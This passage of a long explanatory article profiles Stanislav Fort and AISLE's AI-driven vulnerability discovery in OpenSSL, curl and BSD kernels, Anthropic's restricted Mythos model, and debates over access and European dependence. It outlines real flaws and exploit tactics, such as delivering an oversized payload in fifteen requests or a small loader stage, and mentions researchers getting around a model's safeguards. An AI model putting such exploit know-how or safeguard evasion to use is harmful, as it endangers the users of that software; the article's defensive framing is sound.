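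OpenSSL's chief technology officer, Tomas Mraz, praised the "high quality" of AISLE's reports, and Matt Caswell, executive director of the OpenSSL Foundation, thanked AISLE for its responsible disclosures. OpenSSL has since listed AISLE as a supporter that contributes services, so later praise from the project should be given slightly less weight.

The contribution includes a tool that reviews new code before OpenSSL releases it. Mraz asked it to review a proposed addition, and it flagged six possible problems, including a missing size check. During 2025, AISLE had also caught several flaws in OpenSSL's development versions. Fort regards catching flaws before release as the real goal, though they don't add to a CVE count because they never reach users.

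### Good and bad reports at curl

curl is a free tool and library that programs use to transfer data over the internet, and it runs on billions of devices. Daniel Stenberg, its creator, maintains it with a small team. From 2019 the project ran a bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reporting genuine flaws, and it paid over $90,000 for 81 of them. Then people began to submit text that a chatbot had written about flaws that didn't exist. By July 2025 Stenberg estimated that about a fifth of submissions were AI-written junk, and that only 5% of that year's submissions had turned out to be real vulnerabilities. A false report can take an expert hours to rule out, while its sender spends minutes on it.

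Stenberg announced the end of the bounty on 26 January 2026, the day before OpenSSL published its twelve flaws. Reports still came in, but a few weeks later Stenberg confirmed in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* that the project would pay nothing for them.

During the same months, the curl team was accepting reports from AISLE, which at first used the pseudonym Giant Anteater. Five of these reports had become CVEs by January 2026. AISLE also sent more than 30 other issues directly to the team, and Fort says most were valid.

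The pace picked up in 2026:

| curl release | CVEs published | Found by AISLE |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 (8.18.0) | 6 | 3 |
| June 2026 | 18 | 6 |
| September 2026 (8.22.0) | 10 | 6 |
| October 2026 (8.23.0) | 24 | 18 |

The June figure for AISLE comes from *AISLE Discovers 6 CVEs in curl, Including Oldest Issue Ever* (AISLE, 2026), and the September figure from *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026). With two CVEs from earlier releases, the column adds up to 35. Stenberg gives the same total in *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026) and says that no other group or individual has found as many in curl. The project's tally in Stenberg's *curl 8.23.0* (2026) lists 239 security flaws fixed in curl's history, so AISLE found about one in seven of them.

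The severity objection applies here too. The curl team rated all six of the September flaws low. It released October's version a few weeks early because of a flaw it rated high, a rating it had given only twice since 2021. AISLE found three-quarters of that release's flaws, but not the high-rated one. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, identified it as CVE-2026-92392, which is missing from AISLE's own list of discoveries.

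In September AISLE reported 160 more bugs in curl that it had found while looking for vulnerabilities, many with patches. Most were genuine, though none affected security, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* letter of 25 September 2026. By then Joshua Rogers, an AISLE employee, had written the fourth-highest number of changes to curl's code that year.

### How much outsiders can check

Rogers's work bears on a harder objection, that nobody outside the company can inspect the system, which AISLE sells but has not opened to general examination. When readers asked about the method, Fort said AISLE had found the twelve OpenSSL flaws without formal methods (mathematical proofs about what a program can do) but had since added some. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, saw results like curl's in his own project. "No idea what Aisle is doing differently, but wow", he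 wrote in a comment Fort quotes.

Fort answers such doubts by pointing to the test itself, since a maintainer who reproduces a flaw doesn't need to know how AISLE found it. Reproducing a flaw shows that it is real, but not how much of the work the AI did. Fort says people don't perform the discovery. Stenberg, who has worked with the company more closely than most, credits its accurate findings "backed up by a team of skilled humans". Public records can't settle the matter, because they name people. curl's record for one September flaw lists Fort as the finder, and another curl record lists Rogers. The records also don't show how many hours, how much computing or how many discarded candidates went into each accepted report, the numbers that would matter most to a customer deciding whether to buy the system.

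### Totals, severity and workload

AISLE had listed 381 CVEs in 105 projects by early September 2026. In October, Cohere said AISLE's first year in public had produced more than 500 CVEs across more than 100 codebases. AISLE added another 142 to its list in November, over 100 of them in FFmpeg, a free library for processing video and sound. Because one project can supply that many in a month, the total depends heavily on which software AISLE examines and how readily that software's maintainers issue CVEs. Fort has warned against judging this work by volume, and asks instead how many findings made important software safer.

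The severity figures need more caution than the counts. AISLE classed 186 of the 381 as high or critical, on a scale from 0 to 10 where high begins at 7. Its list gives one of the September curl flaws a score of 7.4, but curl's maintainers, who know how people use the software, rated the same flaw low. They distrust numerical scores in general and use four categories instead.

Even accurate reports create work, because somebody has to confirm each flaw, review the patch, coordinate the announcement and ship a new version. In early 2026 Fort warned that if AI speeds up discovery while the number of people doing these jobs stays the same, it could lead to burnout rather than better security. He compared this to Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of work that can't be sped up to become relatively more expensive as other work gets more efficient. He also expects the customary 90-day wait between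 reporting a flaw and publishing it to change, because it dates from when only people found flaws.

curl's autumn bore him out. In Stenberg's *Daniel's week* letter of 24 October 2026, ten days after the record release, he described receiving about ten new reports a day, with thirteen flaws already confirmed. The team decided to handle reports of low and medium severity in public from then on and keep only the serious ones private. By 5 December, 19 CVEs were waiting for the next release, and the team had put off a batch of 25 low-severity findings from Anthropic until after it, according to Stenberg's letter of that date. He didn't say who had found the 19, so AISLE's total of 35 may soon be out of date.

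Unlike the senders of junk reports, AISLE offsets some of this burden by contributing patches and its employees' work on the code. But the maintainers still have to do the reviewing, and AISLE's success is one reason they have so much to review.

### The sale to Cohere

On 15 October 2026, a year after the launch and a day after curl's release, Cohere announced that it had signed a letter of intent to buy AISLE. Deschamps (2026) reported in *AI firm Cohere to buy cybersecurity company Aisle* that Cohere gave no price or closing date. Cohere sells what it calls sovereign AI, models that a company or government can run under its own control, if necessary on machines without internet access. Such customers often can't send their code to an outside service for checking, so a security system that runs on their own premises suits them.

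On 10 November AISLE announced in its *Newsroom* that the purchase was complete and that it would now serve customers as Cohere Cyber. Cohere announced the purchase three days later, again without giving a price. AISLE's 50 employees joined a company of more than 800, and its Prague office became Cohere's global centre for AI cybersecurity, according to Scott (2026), in *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues*. Vlcek took charge of Cohere Cyber, and Baloo became responsible for security across the whole company.

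Fort's role is closer to research than theirs. As Vice President, AI Security, he leads Cohere's research on the subject and also joins the group that develops and trains its main models. Cohere said it combined the two because security problems are difficult and have verifiable answers, which could make them useful for evaluating and improving models. If a model proposes a patch, a test can show whether the flaw is gone and whether the program still works, whereas most of what people ask language models to write can't be checked in a comparable way.

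## Public arguments about AI security and AI progress

Fort publishes technical studies on AISLE's blog and more combative pieces for non-specialists on Substack. On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, he announced the January OpenSSL results and answered sceptics in the comments. He also answers sceptics in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. He posts on X and Bluesky, and his personal profile invites anyone interested in AI and security to message him on X. He also gives podcast interviews for Czech audiences. AISLE lists one with the news site CzechCrunch from 21 April 2026, under a headline in which he warns that an AI that looks for flaws can also be a weapon.

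### Why Fort expects defenders to gain

On LessWrong in January 2026, Fort wrote that he believed AI would help defenders more than attackers, while admitting that nobody yet knows. He reasoned from AISLE's results that AI can now find large numbers of flaws, even in heavily audited code. He argued that finding flaws was always the hard part, and that repair scales more easily once someone knows what to fix. When OpenSSL's maintainers fix a flaw, every program that uses the library can inherit the fix, so the benefits compound.

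In June, Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* added another argument. A serious attack often chains several flaws together, and the piece compares these flaws to loose bricks in a castle wall. Defenders can fix them without knowing which ones an attacker planned to use. If they fix only a tenth, the attacker can use the others, so how much this helps depends on how many flaws remain, which nobody knows.

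The counts from OpenSSL and curl support the claim that AI can find flaws at scale, but attackers can use the same ability. The Czech AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit (2025) made this point about AISLE's first results in *AISLE discovered three new OpenSSL vulnerabilities*. He took them as evidence of a huge pool of flaws that existing AI could find and exploit. But he didn't think they fitted the story in which a rogue AI easily hacks anything, because automated systems can also repair flaws and defenders will probably start with much more computing power. He thought defence might win outright in the long run, since programs can in principle be proved correct. He was less sure about real programs, because they run on physical machines that no such proof fully describes.

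A commenter whose company made a competing scanner suggested that AISLE's three CVEs might sound rarer than they were. The company had reported similar memory flaws to OpenSSL, and the commenter wasn't sure that any had become CVEs. Fort replied that these flaws were far less serious than Heartbleed, the 2014 OpenSSL flaw that exposed secrets in servers' memory, but that OpenSSL had issued only nine CVEs in all of 2024.

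The claim that finding flaws is the hard part is weaker. Fort himself wrote in a comment under his January post that much of the difficulty lay in earning maintainers' trust and getting patches accepted, and curl's overloaded team would presumably agree. His later studies also set out to show that cheap models can do much of the work of finding flaws. If that is right, attackers can find flaws cheaply too, and defenders run short of people to check the models' findings and fix the flaws.

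Fort limited his claim about the spread of repairs to important projects that people update often. The limit matters because, according to Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, a large fraction of real-world harm comes from flaws that are already public but that only some devices have patched. A published patch can even make unpatched devices, such as a router that nobody updates, easier to attack, because it shows attackers where the flaw was.

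Anthropic also expects defenders to come out ahead in the long term, but it thinks attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies release their models carelessly. Fort disagrees with the company about how to handle that period.

### Small models and the Mythos showcase

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could secure important software before similar models became common.

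Within about a day, Fort published a reply, *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, usually known by its subtitle, "The Jagged Frontier". "Jagged" means that a model may do well on one security task and badly on the next, with little relation to its size or price. Fort took two flaws that Anthropic had showcased, extracted the relevant code and gave it to eight small or cheap models. Most were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

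One flaw was in FreeBSD, a free operating system, in code that checks credentials sent to a network file server. A function in that code builds a message in a 128-byte space. Fixed fields fill 40 bytes, leaving 88, but the function then copies in a credential of up to 400 bytes without checking that it fits. Fort gave the models this one function and told them that the credential's length came from the network. All eight found the overflow, though seven wrongly gave the free space as 96 bytes.

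The other flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, is subtler. TCP, the protocol that carries most internet data, numbers bytes with a 32-bit counter that returns to zero after about four billion. OpenBSD decided which of two numbers came first by the sign of their difference, a method that fails when the numbers are far apart. If they differ by exactly 2³¹, each counts as smaller than the other. An attacker could choose a number that passed two contradictory checks, causing the system to try to write to an address that didn't exist. Fort told the models in his prompt to consider the counter's wraparound, which is a large part of the answer. Even so, only one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b, worked out the whole chain of steps.

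At first, Fort checked for false alarms with only a short textbook exercise, harmless code that looks open to attack. Some small models passed it and many larger ones failed. A reader, Chase Brower, then gave the repaired FreeBSD function to the smallest model, which still reported a flaw. Fort called this a fair test and ran six models three times each on both the flawed and repaired versions. The last column gives his grades for the OpenBSD task.

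| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Recognised the repaired code as safe | OpenBSD grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | D |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B− |

The models found the flaw 18 times out of 18, but they also raised a false alarm on the repaired code 12 times out of 18. A model that labels everything vulnerable would also find the flaw every time, which makes the perfect detection score much less impressive. False alarms should be rarer on ordinary code, since repaired code looks so much like the flawed version. But FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the system, has about 35,000 source files, so a false alarm on just 1% of them would mean 350 bad reports.

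Fort concluded that the system around a model, which chooses the code and filters the answers, matters more than the model. The false alarms show why such a system is necessary, but the study did not test whether a good one can make up for a weak model.

The smaller models also fell short on exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw. Mythos's attack code for FreeBSD was over 1,000 bytes long, but the flaw left room for only about 304, so Mythos delivered it in 15 separate requests. None of the smaller models proposed this, but several suggested other ways around the limit, such as a shorter attack or a small first stage that loads the rest. Fort found these suggestions plausible but didn't run them.

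### From one function to a whole kernel

Readers quickly objected that Fort had done the hardest part for the models by choosing the code. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* likened the test to telling a needle from a single straw. Fort had conceded much of this in the study, describing the results as an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search.

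Ten days after the Mythos announcement, Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning tools, tested the objection. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes giving five models the complete files that contained the two flaws and simply asking them to find a vulnerability. Three were leading commercial models, all more expensive than the ones Fort had used. In 80 attempts, they named the right function as their main finding three times.

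The models did much better when Semgrep gave them only the flawed function, still without hints. All three commercial models recognised the nature of the FreeBSD flaw in every attempt. So the main difficulty with that simpler flaw was choosing the right code, while hints mattered more for the OpenBSD flaw, which the models mostly described only in part. Semgrep got its best results when conventional software picked out promising places for a model to examine. That finding suits Semgrep's business, but it also fits Fort's view that the system around a model matters.

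Fort answered the objection in *System Over Model* by introducing nano-analyzer, a single Python program of about 1,700 lines that reads every file in a project. For each file, a cheap model first writes a briefing that covers, for example, where outside data comes in, and then uses it to look for flaws. The program then tries to reject each finding through further rounds of questioning. The default model was GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest, which Fort says couldn't reliably produce correctly formatted output.

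He first tried six models on the 1,653-line file with the known FreeBSD flaw. They found it in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the repaired file only once. GPT-5.4, which had found it in two of Semgrep's eight whole-file attempts, found it in all three runs. This comparison is the best evidence for Fort's thesis because the model was the same and the system around it had changed. But the test was small, and AISLE built the tool after the flaw was public, with prompts tuned to this general type of error.

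The scan of the entire FreeBSD kernel is harder to dismiss, because nobody knew in advance where the bugs were. It took ten hours and left hundreds of candidates. AISLE's staff reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising with the help of AI coding assistants, and reported several to FreeBSD. The maintainer of the network file code confirmed one bug and accepted a fix. Another, an apparent memory error about 26 years old, was still under investigation when Fort published. All the computing for the project, including a scan of OpenBSD's kernel, cost less than $100.

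So cheap models can find real bugs in a large project without anyone pointing them to the relevant code, if people and stronger AI tools then sort the results. This doesn't make them equal to Mythos. Fort did not report that they rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw, and he wrote that nano-analyzer would probably miss many of the more complex flaws that AISLE's main system had found.

### The claim to match Mythos

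In June 2026 Fort made a bolder claim about that main system. Fort wrote that AISLE matched Mythos at finding zero-days and sometimes beat it, though he didn't claim this for writing exploits or for general reasoning. He compared the public credits for CVEs in three projects:

- **FreeBSD:** three for AISLE and three for Anthropic.
- **OpenSSL, April release:** five for AISLE and one for Anthropic. AISLE had reported that one too, 63 days before the release.
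- **curl:** one low-severity flaw for Mythos. AISLE's share was still unpublished, but it turned out to be six of the 18 flaws in the June release.

The maintainers of each project confirmed the flaws, so they are almost certainly real. But Fort chose the projects and made the comparison himself, and he had an obvious interest in the outcome as a founder of AISLE, which sells an alternative to Mythos. He ended his case for AISLE on the Effective Altruism Forum with a note disclosing his role at the company.

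The FreeBSD tally is less reliable than it appears. In *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*, Fort counts three Anthropic findings among the advisories published in April. The June article also lists three for Anthropic, but includes the showcase flaw from March. If April alone produced three, the total should be four. The April count also credits an Anthropic researcher "using Claude", which may not mean Mythos.

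The curl result has received the most attention. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) explains that someone with access to the model ran the scan for him. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. curl's team accepted one, classed another as an ordinary bug and rejected three. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing". He conceded that the model might do better on other code and that earlier tools, including AISLE's, had already found the easier bugs.

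One critic of the comparison objected that AISLE had been scanning curl for months, while Mythos got a single scan. Fort confirmed that AISLE had started in mid-2025, but replied that it found its six flaws in the version where the Mythos finding was already fixed, so Mythos could have found them too. This is a good answer to the charge that AISLE simply went first, but AISLE still had the benefit of months spent learning what curl's maintainers count as a vulnerability. Other projects also had very different results. Mozilla, for example, attributed 271 of the 423 security bugs it fixed in Firefox in April 2026 to Mythos.

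Fort also cites a ranking by UC Berkeley's Vulnerability Initiative, which tracks flaws found by AI. By his account, it put AISLE first in three of eight categories, including the total number of confirmed flaws, and Anthropic first in one. The ranking is more independent than his own tally, but it also relies on public CVEs, which leave out flaws a company has found but not yet disclosed.

The claim about open-weight models needs the most qualification, because the CVE credits don't show what AISLE could have found with those models alone. The June article describes AISLE's system as using "widely available or open-source-derived models", and says it can run on a customer's own machines with no outside connection. But Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports Fort's fuller description, in which AISLE combines proprietary models with open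 ones it has trained further. In April he had said that Anthropic's models were among those it used.

### Access to strong models and Europe's dependence

Fort concludes that restricting models like Mythos does more harm than good for defence. He argued in April that restriction puts an essential defensive ability in one company's hands and may discourage organizations from using the tools they already have. When he released nano-analyzer as open source, he wrote that hiding tools that find flaws doesn't make software safer. AISLE, however, sells its main system and keeps it closed.

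Fort's comparisons don't cover the ability behind Anthropic's case for restriction, which is turning flaws into complete attacks. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, explain that this ability worried Anthropic most. In a test on the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Mythos achieved full control with 16 to 18 of 41 known bugs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so with one or two. Fort grants that this ability may be frightening but answers that defenders mostly need to find and fix flaws. That is true, but a restriction meant to slow attackers has to be judged by what attackers would gain.

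A temporary restriction could still be worthwhile. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that the best open-weight model it had tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, performed about as well on narrow security tasks as a closed model from February. On that measure, defenders have roughly four months before anyone can download a comparable model without safeguards. That may be enough time to repair a browser, but it is unlikely to be enough to repair every device in a hospital. Anthropic also helps maintainers without giving them the model. Through its OSS-Scanner service, it runs the scans itself and sends each project the findings. Stenberg reported that the curl maintainer Max Dymond signed the project up at the end of October.

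Other critics of the restricted release care more about who decides. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, told Fortune (2026) that it made no sense for private individuals to decide the fate of everyone else's infrastructure. Fort worries about governments as well as companies. In a spring 2026 keynote at NATO headquarters in Brussels, he warned officials from member states that a single US directive could take away any cyberdefence that depended on one American company.

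By his account, it happened three weeks later, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off non-US nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order came after Amazon's chief executive reported that the company's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*. Later in June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a limited group of approved organizations, Axios reported.

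Fort proposes that Europeans run security systems they control, on models they have already downloaded. No supplier can switch off a downloaded model, but a supplier can decline to release the next version, and few of the strong open-weight models are European. Of the eight models in his April study, seven came from American or Chinese companies. The eighth, Codestral, from the French company Mistral, got a D on the OpenBSD task.

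The legal scholar Barczentewicz, in *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, argues that Europe needs to keep access to the best models, because even a brief lead can be a huge advantage in cybersecurity. He wants Europe to become less dependent on the United States, but also to make the United States more dependent on Europe, so that cutting off access would hurt both. The policy analysts Allison and Rugova recommend systems that can switch between several models, as a partial solution that would not make Europe self-sufficient. AISLE's mixture of models already works somewhat like this, and it protects better against losing one supplier than against falling behind all of them.

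### Alignment and the pace of progress

Fort calls himself a fan of progress and an optimist about technological solutions, and he has said much more about what AI can do than about when. In a Czech podcast he predicted that 2026 would be the year when AI agents began to do economically important work. He credited reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and said they could handle longer tasks each month. He thought they were close to programming at the level of elite humans with little supervision. AISLE's results in 2026 support this for at least one kind of programming work.

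He is more sceptical about sudden leaps. In June he denied that Mythos was a step change in finding zero-days, but accepted that it was probably much more powerful in general. AISI, which tests a wider range of hacking skills, counted Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps since it began testing. Both can be right if the models improved mostly at carrying out attacks.

Fort says little about alignment in his posts about security, although he used to work on Anthropic's Alignment team. In them he gives neither a probability of an AI catastrophe nor a plan for preventing one. He came closest in January 2026, when he said AISLE's purpose was to secure civilization's software before strong AI systems become ubiquitous. More secure software would limit the damage a hostile AI could do, whatever made it hostile, but it would not make the AI itself safer.
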